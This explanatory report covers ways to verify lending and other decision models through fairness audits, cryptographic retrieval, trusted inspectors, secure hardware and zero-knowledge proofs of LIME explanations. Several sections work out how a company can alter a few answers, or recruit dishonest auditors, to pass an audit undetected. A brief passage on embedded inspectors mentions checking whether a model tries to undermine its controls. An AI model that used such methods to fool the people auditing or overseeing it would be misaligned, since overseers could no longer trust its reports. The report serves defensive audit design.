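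## Can black-box audits withstand a company that changes its answers?

An auditor who can query the bank's model can ignore its explanations and measure whether it approves one group more often than another. This black-box fairness audit still depends on true answers, and a bank that would fail it has a motive to give false ones.

### How an ordinary audit works

An audit of the bank's loan decisions has four steps:

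1. The auditor assembles n applications, real or invented, and notes which of two groups each applicant belongs to.
2. The auditor sends them to the bank, whose system answers yes or no to each.
3. The auditor calculates the share of approvals in each group and subtracts one from the other. The difference is the *demographic parity gap*, d = p₁ − p₀.
4. The bank passes if the size of the gap is no more than a tolerance ε that the auditor fixed beforehand.

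Suppose the auditor sends the applications of 200 men and 200 women, and the bank approves 120 of the men and 106 of the women. The approval rates are 60% and 53%, so the gap is 7 percentage points. If the largest allowed gap is 5 points, the bank fails the audit.

The auditor can calculate the gap without knowing which applicants would have repaid a loan or why the bank refused anyone. The result shows that the model's outcomes differ between the groups, but not why. The bank's score ignores sex but counts income, so if the men earn more, the bank will approve more of them. A failed audit is therefore a reason to question the bank, but it doesn't prove that the model used sex.

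The audit's result also depends on the fairness standard. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, regard a small gap between the rates as a stricter requirement. The bank would meet the four-fifths rule, since 53% is about 88% of 60%.

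Chance also affects the measured gap, which typically differs by about 5 points from the gap among all applicants when each group has 200 people. A measured gap of 7 points is therefore compatible with a true gap anywhere from about −3 to 17 points. Halving this error takes four times as many people.

### Two changed answers can be enough

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that auditors currently have to notify companies before an audit. The bank may therefore know which applications come from the auditor and treat them differently.

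*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from advertising, based on a 2025 Reuters report. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads it found in Japan, which was cheaper than checking all advertisers.

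A bank could do something similar by overriding its model's answers to a few of the auditor's applications. Each changed answer moves the approval rate of a group by one divided by the size of that group. To bring a gap d down to the tolerance, the bank has to change at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. In the example, the bank has to hide 2 points, so it needs 0.02 × 200 = 4 changed answers. If it approves four more women, their rate rises to 55% and the bank passes. To hide an excess of 1 point, it needs only two changed answers out of 400.

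An unbalanced audit is even easier to cheat. If only 40 of the 400 applicants are women, each changed answer for a woman moves the gap by 2.5 points, so changing one answer is enough to hide an excess of 1 point. Hiding a large excess takes more changes, and in the balanced audit the bank would have to change 40 answers to hide 20 points.

The auditor can try to catch the bank with check cases, which are applications whose true answers the auditor already knows. Suppose the auditor includes k of them, and the bank fails to recognise each one with probability q. If the bank changes m of the n answers at random, it changes any given check case with probability qm/n. The chance that it changes at least one of them, and so exposes itself, is

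1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

With 20 check cases that the bank never recognises, the auditor has about a 10% chance of detecting two changed answers out of 400, and about an 88% chance of detecting 40. If the bank recognises half of the check cases, the chance of detecting 40 falls to 64%. The auditor would need about 140 check cases for an even chance of detecting two changed answers.

Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the true answers from crowdworkers or from the company's public service. Crowdworkers can only supply what the answer should have been, and an honest model also makes mistakes, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the company changed its answers. For a lender, the better source is a decision it has already sent to a real applicant, because any contradiction is then between two of the lender's own answers.

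### Changing the model after the audit

A bank can also answer every question truthfully and then change its model the next day. Yan and Zhang look for estimates of the gap that would still hold after such a change. They assume that the auditor knows which family the model belongs to, such as linear models, and that the bank will not contradict its earlier answers, because the auditor could ask again.

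After each answer, the auditor rules out every model in the family that would have produced a different answer, then finds the largest and smallest gaps among the remaining models. Once these differ by at most 2ε, their midpoint is within ε of the true gap, whichever remaining model the bank uses.

Suppose the auditor knows that the bank lends to everyone whose balance is above some cut-off, but not what the cut-off is. The auditor has a list of 1,000 applicants with different balances. The auditor can settle all 1,000 decisions with ten questions by asking about the applicant with the middle balance, then about the middle of the half still uncertain, and so on. The bank can't change any of these decisions later without contradicting an earlier answer or abandoning the cut-off rule. Ten questions about random applicants would typically leave the bank free to change about 180 decisions.

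Finding the best questions, or even roughly estimating how many the auditor needs, is computationally intractable for larger families of models. Yan and Zhang therefore also give a faster method that comes close to the optimum. The software in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) picks the next question by looking for two models that fit all the answers so far, one with a high gap and one with a low gap, and asking about a case on which they disagree.

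Yan and Zhang tested their method on logistic regression models, using the COMPAS data and records of student performance, with 20 to 120 questions per audit. At every number of questions, their method left the bank less room than random sampling did to change the gap later. It did not always give the best estimate of the current gap.

Well-chosen questions can expose a company's confidential model. The auditor learns the bank's entire rule for these 1,000 people from the answers to the ten questions about the cut-off. *Efficient Active Auditing* compares auditing methods by how many individual predictions they expose, since an outsider could use the predictions to copy the model.

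The approach works only if the family is restrictive. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a family so flexible that some model in it fits any set of answers. They prove that the distance between the largest and smallest possible gap is then

2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 0 audited).

The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a distance of 2 means that the auditor knows nothing about what the bank might do next. Auditing 10% of each group reduces this distance only to 1.8, and reducing it to 0.1 would require asking about 95% of all applicants. Choosing applicants carefully works no better than choosing them at random. The same is true if the bank does not disclose the model family.

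This result covers extreme cases that no lender would choose. The bank would reach the largest gap only by approving every unaudited member of one group and refusing every unaudited member of the other. The theorem therefore limits what the auditor can guarantee, but doesn't predict what a bank would do.

Godinot and colleagues measured how much room a company has to change its answers. They trained linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model with many different settings on three datasets, and audited a random tenth of each dataset. On two of the datasets, some tree-based models left almost the maximum room for change, a distance of 2. But on the two larger datasets, the settings that gave the best predictions produced models that were easy to audit, so an honest bank would probably choose a model that leaves it little room to change its answers.

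A dishonest bank could choose the settings that are hardest to audit. In most of the tests, doing so reduced accuracy by less than 1%. An auditor who knows the settings could at least ask the bank to justify them. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or should require certificates from companies.

All of this protects the auditor only if the bank treats the audited cases the same way outside the audit. If the bank changes its answers only for the auditor, it can repeat the false answers whenever the auditor asks again.

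### What the auditor knows privately

An auditor who has a rough idea of the right answers may notice that the bank is overriding its model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suppose that the auditor holds cases with known outcomes, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid. The auditor asks the bank to decide these cases and counts how often its answers disagree with the outcomes. If the bank's answers disagree more often than a competent model's would, the auditor concludes that the bank has tampered with its answers.

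This works only if the auditor keeps the cases secret. If the bank knows the outcomes and the error threshold, it can look for answers that give both groups the same approval rate and still stay below the threshold. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that such answers exist whenever the auditor's knowledge doesn't rule out that the bank is fair. If it did rule that out, the audit would be unnecessary. The result covers any knowledge that the bank also has, including public test data and the model family the bank declared.

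When the auditor uses secret cases, the chance of detection depends on their recorded outcomes. A bank that cheats efficiently changes only as many answers as it needs to make the approval rates equal. If the outcomes differ widely between the groups, these changes can move its answers far enough from the outcomes to exceed the threshold. If the outcomes are already equal between the groups, the auditor cannot detect the cheat this way.

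Finding the fewest changes is the same mathematical problem as reducing bias in a model, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used four existing bias-reduction methods to simulate a cheating company. They tested models that predict employment from US census data and others that recognise features in photographs of celebrities. The simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points.

The researchers then increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. A company could no longer hide any of the gap in a model that detects whether someone is smiling, but it could still hide part of the gap in the other tests. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models all make few errors and the auditor can set a low threshold.

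Lending is closer to the harder tests. The models that Godinot and colleagues trained in 2026 on credit card defaults were right about 82% of the time. An honest model with that accuracy would disagree with the known outcome in about 72 of 400 cases, so a few deliberately changed answers would be hard to notice. The auditor also can't know whether people refused by every bank would have repaid, so the private cases will mostly describe people who once got a loan.

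### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

The bank can't tailor its answers to the audit if it doesn't know which ones the auditor will read. This is the idea behind R²esPIR, the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper:

1. The auditor and the bank agree on a large candidate set of N applications.
2. The bank writes down its decision on every candidate and gives the auditor a short digest, which fixes the whole list in the way a commitment does.
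3. The auditor draws n of the candidates at random and retrieves only the decisions on those.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the retrieved decisions, as in an ordinary audit.

The third step uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without letting the owner learn which one. In outline, the auditor sends an encrypted row of numbers, with a one at the position of the wanted entry and zeros everywhere else. The bank multiplies this encrypted row by its list of decisions without learning where the one is. The zeros cancel the other entries, and the auditor decrypts the result to get the wanted one. The auditor can also use the digest to check that the bank hasn't altered the list in the meantime.

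One lookup took about a millisecond and used 8 KiB of data with a 128 KiB database, which has room for about a million yes-or-no decisions. The bank has to run its model on every candidate, but it doesn't need to change the model.

Let d now be the gap across the whole candidate set, and N_min the size of the smaller group in it. Theorem 1 of the paper gives a number of changed decisions with which the bank can pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

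m = (|d| − ε + γ) × N_min, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min).

This number is higher than in an ordinary audit for two reasons. The bank has to spread its changes over the whole candidate set, so N_min replaces n_min. The bank also needs a safety margin γ, because the gap in the auditor's random draw could be larger than the gap in the full list.

Suppose the auditor reads 20,000 of 100,000 decisions, half from each group. The gap between the groups is 6 points and the tolerance is 5. In an ordinary audit, the bank could pass by changing 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 of its 20,000 answers, or 0.5%. Under R²esPIR, a bank that wants a 95% chance of passing must bring the gap about 3 points below the tolerance, which means changing about 1,980 of its 100,000 answers, or 2%. If the auditor has 20 check cases that the bank can't recognise, the chance of detecting the changes is about 10% in the ordinary audit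 and 33% under R²esPIR.

The longer list alone would not have this effect, because the detection formula depends on the share of answers changed. Multiplying both the changed answers and the total by five would leave that share at 0.5%. The share rises fourfold only because the safety margin forces the bank to aim for a gap of about 2 points instead of 5.

A smaller audit increases the margin the bank must allow for, but it also makes the result less reliable. With 400 cases, the margin is about 21 points, so with a tolerance of 5 points the bank can't meet the theorem's condition even by removing the gap entirely. Even if an honest bank approves exactly half of each group among 2,000 candidates, a random draw of 400 will show a gap of more than 5 points about a quarter of the time.

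Theorem 1 gives a number of changes that is enough for the bank to be safe, but that number isn't a required minimum. A bank that accepts a higher risk of failing can make fewer.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for models trained on three datasets. They set the tolerance at half each model's gap, made the candidate set twice as large as the audit, and assumed 50 check cases, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

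| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, R²esPIR | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 (2.8%) | 156 of 2,778 (5.6%) | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, sex | 38 of 6,750 (0.6%) | 152 of 13,500 (1.1%) | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card defaults, marriage | 14 of 6,750 (0.2%) | 56 of 13,500 (0.4%) | 8% | 15% |
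| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 7 of 18,225 (0.04%) | 26 of 36,450 (0.07%) | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The share of changed answers roughly doubles in every row because of the set-up. In the ordinary audit, the company removes half of the gap, which is just enough to pass. Under R²esPIR, the safety margin was larger than the tolerance in all of these cases, so the researchers assumed that the company would remove the whole gap, which takes twice as many changes relative to the size of the list. A company that removed less would be harder to detect but more likely to fail the audit.

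The table also shows that detecting the changes depends heavily on the size of the gap and of the smaller group. The Twitter model had a gap of less than 1 point, and the smaller language group made up only 8% of the candidates. The company could hide the gap with so few changes that even 50 check cases would almost never reveal them.

Godinot and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in R²esPIR. The bank knows the candidate set, so it can give fair answers about these people and treat everyone else as before. Godinot and colleagues would prefer that the bank run its model on encrypted applications and never learn what the auditor asked, but this is still slow and often requires changes to the model. An easier improvement would be to fill the candidate set with real past applicants. The bank wouldn't know which of them had shown the auditor their decision letters, so any changed answer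 could contradict a letter the auditor had seen.

### When an auditor is dishonest

A company can also cheat through the auditors. Realistic test cases, such as patient records or job applications, are sensitive and scattered among many organisations. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies audits in which several organisations test a model on their own cases and share only four counts each: the number of cases from each of two groups, and the number in each group that received a positive decision. Adding up the counts gives the same gap between the groups that one auditor with all the cases would find.

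Nobody can check another auditor's counts, so an auditor who works for the company can invent them. In one test, 20 honest auditors examined a language model that flagged comments mentioning Muslims as toxic more often than comments mentioning Christians, by about 23 points. Two dishonest auditors were enough to bring the measured gap below the 5-point tolerance.

An honest organisation may have unusual cases, so discarding unusual reports doesn't solve the problem. Biswas and colleagues' system, AUDITOPUS, instead compares each auditor's reports with that auditor's earlier ones. Each auditor asks 300 questions per round and reports the new counts. The other auditors calculate how many standard deviations each count is from the value predicted by that auditor's earlier reports. They cap the largest deviation, S, at 8 and weight the new counts by 1/(1 + S)².

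For example, a dishonest auditor may begin with a neutral report in which half of the decisions are positive, then claim that all 150 decisions for one group were positive. That claim is about 12 standard deviations from the prediction, so the new counts receive a weight of only 1/81.

The researchers tested AUDITOPUS on a language model that guesses people's occupations from short biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones. It reduced the share of audits that wrongly declared the model fair from 97% without a defence to 3%. All the remaining errors came from the case with the smallest true gap, about 6 points, where a slight shift changes the verdict. With 19 dishonest auditors, 20% of the audits in that case were wrong.

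The system can detect these dishonest auditors because they keep adjusting their counts to cancel out what the honest ones report. An auditor who invented the same rates in every round would raise no suspicion, but would find it harder to produce a particular result. AUDITOPUS also depends on the company being unable to tell auditors from ordinary users, and so answering both in the same way. It offers no protection against a company that recognises the auditors and changes its answers.

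### Many decisions and one refusal

Even an audit that no one has manipulated would not tell the applicant why the bank refused the loan. If the bank had approved this applicant and refused someone else from the same group, the approval rates and the gap would be the same. The audit limits how many people in each group the bank refuses, but not which people or why.

A failed audit doesn't explain the refusal either. If the bank's model deducted points for certain postcodes, an audit might find a large gap between two ethnic groups. That gap would be a problem with the model, but the bank would have refused this applicant even without the deduction.

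The digest in R²esPIR doesn't fill this gap, because it fixes only a list of decisions, not the model or the reasons. An auditor could retrieve the applicant's decision and confirm that it matches the letter, but a letter with false reasons would also pass, so the explanations themselves need to be checked. With a cryptographic proof of fairness, the auditor wouldn't have to trust the bank's answers, but it too would cover the treatment of groups rather than the reason for one refusal.

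## Can trusted inspectors or secure hardware do the checking?

A court-appointed expert or an official at a data protection authority, sworn to secrecy, could run the bank's model in private and compare the result with the explanation in the applicant's letter. EU law already lets courts and authorities see trade secrets in such disputes, though it doesn't require them to test the explanation.

### How an expert would check one letter

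For the refused loan, the expert could take these steps:

1. Collect the model, the explanation software with its settings and random seed, the bank's record of the application, and the letter.
2. Ask the applicant whether the recorded inputs are correct.
3. Run the model on those inputs and on a few hundred past applications, and compare the scores with the bank's records.
4. Run the explanation method and compare the reasons with those in the letter.
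5. Run the model on nearby inputs to measure how well the explanation matches its behaviour.

Rerunning past applications helps to show whether the bank handed over the right model. Suppose the bank supplies a version without its postcode rule, and the rule changes 2% of decisions. The expert would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch by rerunning 150 past applications. Comparing scores reveals more than comparing decisions. For an applicant from a penalised postcode, the bank's records would show a score of 43, but the substitute model would give 58.

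A dishonest bank could rewrite its records to fit the substitute. The expert therefore needs some records the bank can't alter, such as letters customers kept or scores a credit bureau sold to its clients. If the bank had published a commitment before it took any applications, the expert could also rule out a model built for the inspection.

If the bank didn't keep the random seed, the expert can't reproduce a LIME list exactly, but can run LIME 1,000 times and count how often the list in the letter comes up. Suppose a tenth of the runs leave out postcode. One letter without it could easily be due to chance. But if the expert checks 100 such cases and none of the letters mentions postcode, the bank has almost certainly been choosing its lists, because only about ten letters would omit postcode by chance.

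The applicant sees only the conclusion of this work, so they have to trust that the expert was competent and independent, and really tested their letter.

### How much does an inspector need to see?

The expert could do all of this by running the model, without looking at the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more access than that. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs has to guess which inputs to try, because there are far too many to try them all. The auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately, such as a filter that changes the model's output before anyone sees it. Explanations computed from inputs and outputs alone are often unreliable too, because counterfactual methods can fail to identify which inputs cause a decision.

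Inspecting a model's internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Ordinary testing can only find examples of pandering or fail to find them. But if a classifier can't predict from the model's internal values whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. In the simpler case of the bank's model, an expert who reads the weights sees at once that age has a weight of zero, whereas an expert who only submits test applications would first have to know that the model is linear to reach the same conclusion.

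The weights don't reveal everything, though. If an employee deletes postcode from the list of reasons, the model stays the same, so the expert would need the code that produces the letters or the bank's internal records to find the deletion. This is a good argument for outside-the-box access.

Most of the evidence that white-box access helps comes from image and language models, where gradients make it much easier to find inputs that cause failures. The benefit is less certain for a credit model made of hundreds of decision trees, which has no useful gradients.

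According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways than source-code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a more careful case for black-box audits, which work on any type of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. It also says that the results of these audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the company gives auditors the same answers as customers.

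Leaks are the main worry about giving auditors deeper access. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work through an interface that runs their tests on the weights but doesn't let them copy the weights. Such an interface is difficult to design because some intermediate values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Alternatively, they could work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

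They acknowledge that on-site visits are costly, but give no estimate. If checking one refusal letter took an expert a day, checking 50,000 a year would take more than 200 full-time experts. A regulator could realistically inspect only a sample, or wait for complaints.

Access doesn't guarantee that an auditor is independent either. US law restricts conflicts of interest among financial auditors, and Casper and colleagues see these rules as a template for AI audits. They warn that a poor audit can be worse than none if it gives people unjustified confidence in a system.

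### Inspectors inside AI companies

Two leading AI developers began admitting outside inspectors in the autumn of 2026. The inspectors check safety, such as whether a model tries to undermine the controls on it, rather than explanations to customers. But the arrangements show how confidential inspection works when the company sets the terms.

In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive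 findings.

The first results appeared in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A court or a data protection authority is in a stronger position because its powers come from the law.

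In November, OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI with an agreed scope of access, and may publicly describe the limits they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

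### How secure hardware works

With secure hardware, the applicant would rely on a chip's signature instead of an inspector's word. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer that isolates a program so that even the machine's owner can't read its memory or interfere with it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a small, shielded computer inside a computer.

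The method relies on *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one weight in a model produces a different one. To explain the refused loan, the bank's computer would do the following:

1. The chip loads a publicly known program that contains the explanation method, and computes the program's hash, called its *measurement*.
2. The program creates an encryption key, and the chip signs a statement that links this key to the measurement.
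3. The bank checks the statement, encrypts its weights with the key and sends them to the program.
4. The program runs the model on the applicant's inputs, then runs LIME on the same model.
5. The chip signs a second statement, which contains the measurement and the hashes of the model, the inputs, the decision and the explanation.

Producing such signed statements is called *attestation*. The applicant's software checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurement matches that of the approved program. It then hashes the applicant's inputs and letter and compares the hashes with those in the statement. If the bank has published the hash of its model, the software can also check that every customer's explanation comes from the same model.

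A plain hash would not keep a very simple model secret. An outsider could hash every plausible set of three weights until one matched, so the bank would have to mix in a secret random number, as it does in a commitment.

### What has been built, and what it costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a system for auditing language models. The company and the auditor each send encrypted files to the protected area, so the auditor never sees the weights and the company never sees the test questions. The chip then signs the test result. Each user can later receive a signed statement that an answer came from the model that produced that result.

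They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the protected area, about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on an ordinary processor and 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip. The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with their own protected mode could reduce the overhead to about five times.

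The model also had to be compressed to fit in limited memory, and this reduced its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses models closer in size to a bank's. Its system can attest how a company trained a model, how accurate it is, and which output it gave for a particular input. Attesting the training or the accuracy added less than 0.4% to the running time.

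For a small model, signing the attestation can take longer than making the prediction. The smallest model, which predicts income from census data, took 0.75 milliseconds per prediction, and attestation added about 30 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues propose that the chip attest once to a signing key held by the program, which then signs each prediction. This added 0.9 milliseconds. For an image model with 14.7 million parameters, full attestation added 127 milliseconds to a prediction time of 352 milliseconds.

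These figures don't include the slowdown from running a model in secure hardware. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which image models took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long to run in secure hardware as they did normally.

Neither Schnabl's nor Duddu's system has attested an explanation. Duddu and colleagues write that explanations "will be handled like" predictions, but they did not build or measure this. Attesting an explanation should be quick for a small model. Computing one prediction took 0.15 milliseconds on the census model, so doing this for 5,000 LIME neighbours would take less than a second, and the signature would add only 30 milliseconds. The program would also have to fix the random seed so that the bank couldn't pick from several signed explanations.

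### What the signature rests on

The applicant has to trust the chip maker or, for some systems, the cloud company that designed the hardware (Amazon, for Schnabl's prototype). The bank could run the same explanation on hardware from several makers and let applicants decide which signature to believe. But each additional maker increases the bank's risk, since a weakness in any one system could expose the weights.

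The hardware must also withstand attacks, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory use. If the bank runs its own model on its own machine, a leak reveals the model's weights only to the bank, which already has them. A leaked signing key is far more serious for the applicant, because the bank could then sign any explanation and the applicant's software would accept it.

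Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protection. Schnabl and colleagues cite 2025 work on memory aliasing, in which two memory addresses lead to the same place, letting an attacker use one to reach data stored under the other. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept traffic between a server's processor and its memory. In some cases it recovered signing keys from fully updated machines.

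Physical attacks like this one matter a great deal because the party with a motive to cheat may own the machine. An applicant has better reason to trust a signature if the computer is in a data centre that this party does not own. Godinot and colleagues cite such physical constraints, along with the need to trust the manufacturer, as reasons secure hardware is of limited use to regulators.

Once researchers have found a weakness, customers' software can refuse statements from the affected versions, but this doesn't help much with an old explanation. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the Court of Justice's judgment. Someone who broke the chip in the meantime could have forged a statement dated 2019. Schnabl and colleagues publish audit results in a public log, which makes backdating harder.

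Finally, **someone must approve the code**. A signature shows which program ran, but the program could contain a mistake or leave out postcodes on purpose. Few applicants could read the code, so they would rely on a regulator or a consumer group to examine it and publish the correct measurement. This is still inspection, but the inspector doesn't need to see the weights, and one approved program can serve every customer.

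### How the three approaches compare

With a zero-knowledge proof, the applicant wouldn't have to trust a chip, but the proof requires much more computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues needed 0.4 to 0.7 seconds to prove one prediction by a small model for income or credit data, roughly 100,000 times as long as making the prediction. Proving a prediction by their largest model, an image network with 3.5 million parameters, took about 8 seconds. An explanation requires many predictions, so proving an explanation the same way would take longer.

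A proof also covers only the model the company committed to, which may not be the one it uses to make decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest using secure hardware to attest which model is running and a zero-knowledge proof to establish facts about that model.

| | Trusted inspector | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the customer must trust | The inspector, and the company to hand over the real model and records | The chip maker, whoever has physical access to the machine, and whoever approved the code | Whoever checked the proof software and the statement it proves, and for some systems whoever set them up |
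| Cost | An expert's time for every case | About 1 to 2 times the normal computing time, plus up to 30 milliseconds for a signature | Roughly 100,000 times the normal computing time for one prediction by a small model |
| Model size handled | Any model the company can run | 8 billion parameters, compressed (Schnabl and colleagues) | 3.5 million parameters (Scaramuzza and colleagues) |
| What the customer receives | A conclusion, possibly without the evidence | A signed statement that software can check | A proof that software can check |

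## How does a cryptographic proof of an explanation work, and what does it cost?

For a small neural network, a company can prove a LIME explanation in about a minute and a half, and the customer's software can check the proof in about a tenth of a second. Yadav and colleagues showed this with ExpProof, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They first had to rebuild LIME from steps that take little computation to prove.

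### What ExpProof promises

ExpProof aims to ensure that the company uses one model for every customer, runs the stated version of LIME correctly, and takes the decision and its explanation from the same model. It also aims to keep the weights confidential and to be sound and complete.

A commitment to the weights holds the company to one model if every customer sees the same commitment. Otherwise, a bank could publish one commitment on its website, send a different one to an applicant, and use a special model for that applicant. The applicant's software should therefore take the commitment from a public register rather than from the bank's letter.

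Yadav and colleagues assume that the company trained its model honestly, that the LIME settings are public and fair, and that the company doesn't know in advance who will apply. After that, the company may try to cheat by changing a decision, swapping the model or tampering with the explanation method. A company that trained its model to have harmless-looking explanations would violate the first assumption, and ExpProof would not catch it.

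### From application to proof

For the refused loan, the protocol would run as follows:

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights and another to a secret random number, r₁. The LIME settings and the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers, are public.
2. The applicant's software sends the applicant's inputs and a fresh random number, r₂.
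3. The bank adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate 300 artificial neighbours.
4. The bank runs its model on the applicant and the neighbours, fits LIME's line, and picks the K largest coefficients.
5. The bank sends back the decision, the explanation and a proof.
6. The applicant's software checks the proof against the inputs, r₂, the decision, the explanation, the settings and the two commitments.

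The applicant never sees the weights, r₁ or the neighbours. If the check succeeds, the applicant knows that the committed weights produce this refusal on these inputs, and that LIME produces this explanation from the same weights.

The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number because neither should control the neighbours. If the bank picked the number alone, it could try many and keep the explanation it liked best. Letting the applicant pick it alone would tell them exactly which neighbours the bank had used, which would help someone trying to copy the model.

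Adding the numbers solves both problems. Suppose each number is a single digit and sums wrap around after 9. If the bank has committed to 7 and the applicant sends 5, the sum is 12, which wraps to 2. The applicant's digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the wrapped sum is too, whichever digit the bank chose earlier. The actual numbers have about 77 digits, but the same argument applies.

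The bank could still cheat, because it can compute the explanation before it replies. If it dislikes the result, it could pretend that the connection failed and ask for a new random number. To prevent this, the applicant's software should send the same number again.

### Rebuilding LIME for a proof

ExpProof uses the Halo2 proof system, which works on additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The ezkl software library translates machine-learning models into these operations, and Yadav and colleagues wrote about 3,700 lines of code to add LIME.

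The first obstacle is that the model's weights are decimals. The researchers rounded them to four places and treated them as whole numbers, so a weight of 0.73518 becomes 7,352 ten-thousandths. This rounding reduced the accuracy of their neural networks by about 1%. A bank would have to use the rounded model for its real decisions too. Otherwise, it might refuse an applicant near the pass mark whom the committed, rounded model would accept, and it couldn't prove that refusal.

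Next, the bank needs random neighbours that it can prove it didn't choose. ExpProof generates them with Poseidon, a hash function whose outputs look random. The bank hashes the sum of the two random numbers together with a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on) and cuts each result into shorter numbers. If each short number is 10 bits long, a 254-bit hash yields 25 of them. With three inputs and 300 neighbours, the bank needs 900 short numbers, or 36 hashes. The proof shows that the bank computed every hash correctly and that the pieces of each hash recombine into the original.

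These numbers are spread evenly across a range. Gaussian sampling needs neighbours that cluster around the applicant in a bell curve, so the software uses a table to convert each number. When the numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1, 0.50 gives the applicant's own value and 0.84 gives a value about one standard deviation higher.

Poseidon takes much less computation to prove than an ordinary hash function. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that proving one step of the standard function SHA-256 can take tens of thousands of elementary checks, while Poseidon often needs only hundreds.

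LIME also gives close neighbours more weight, using an exponential function that Halo2 can't compute directly, so ExpProof again uses a table. The bank looks up the value it needs, and the proof shows that the table pairs that value with the right distance.

The proof must cover 301 runs of the model, one for the applicant and 300 for the neighbours. It also shows that the K coefficients in the explanation are the largest.

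### Checking the line without fitting it

The hardest part of LIME to prove is finding the line that best fits the neighbours' outputs, with a penalty for large coefficients. Software usually finds this line by improving it in many small steps, and proving each step would take a lot of computation. ExpProof lets the bank find the line by any method and prove only that no other line would be noticeably better.

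A case with a single coefficient w shows how. Suppose the quantity to minimise is

l(w) = ½(w − 3)² + |w|.

The first term measures how badly the line fits, and the second is the penalty. The minimum is 2.5, at w = 2. Now suppose the bank offers w = 1.9. Anyone can work out that l(1.9) = 0.605 + 1.9 = 2.505, but that doesn't show how much lower l could go. A second function, called the *dual*, provides the missing limit:

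g(v) = −½v² − 3v, for any v from −1 to 1.

No value of g is ever higher than any value of l. To see why, note that ½(w − 3 − v)² can't be negative, so ½(w − 3)² + ½v² is at least v(w − 3). It follows that

l(w) − g(v) ≥ v(w − 3) + 3v + |w| = vw + |w|,

which can't be negative when v is between −1 and 1.

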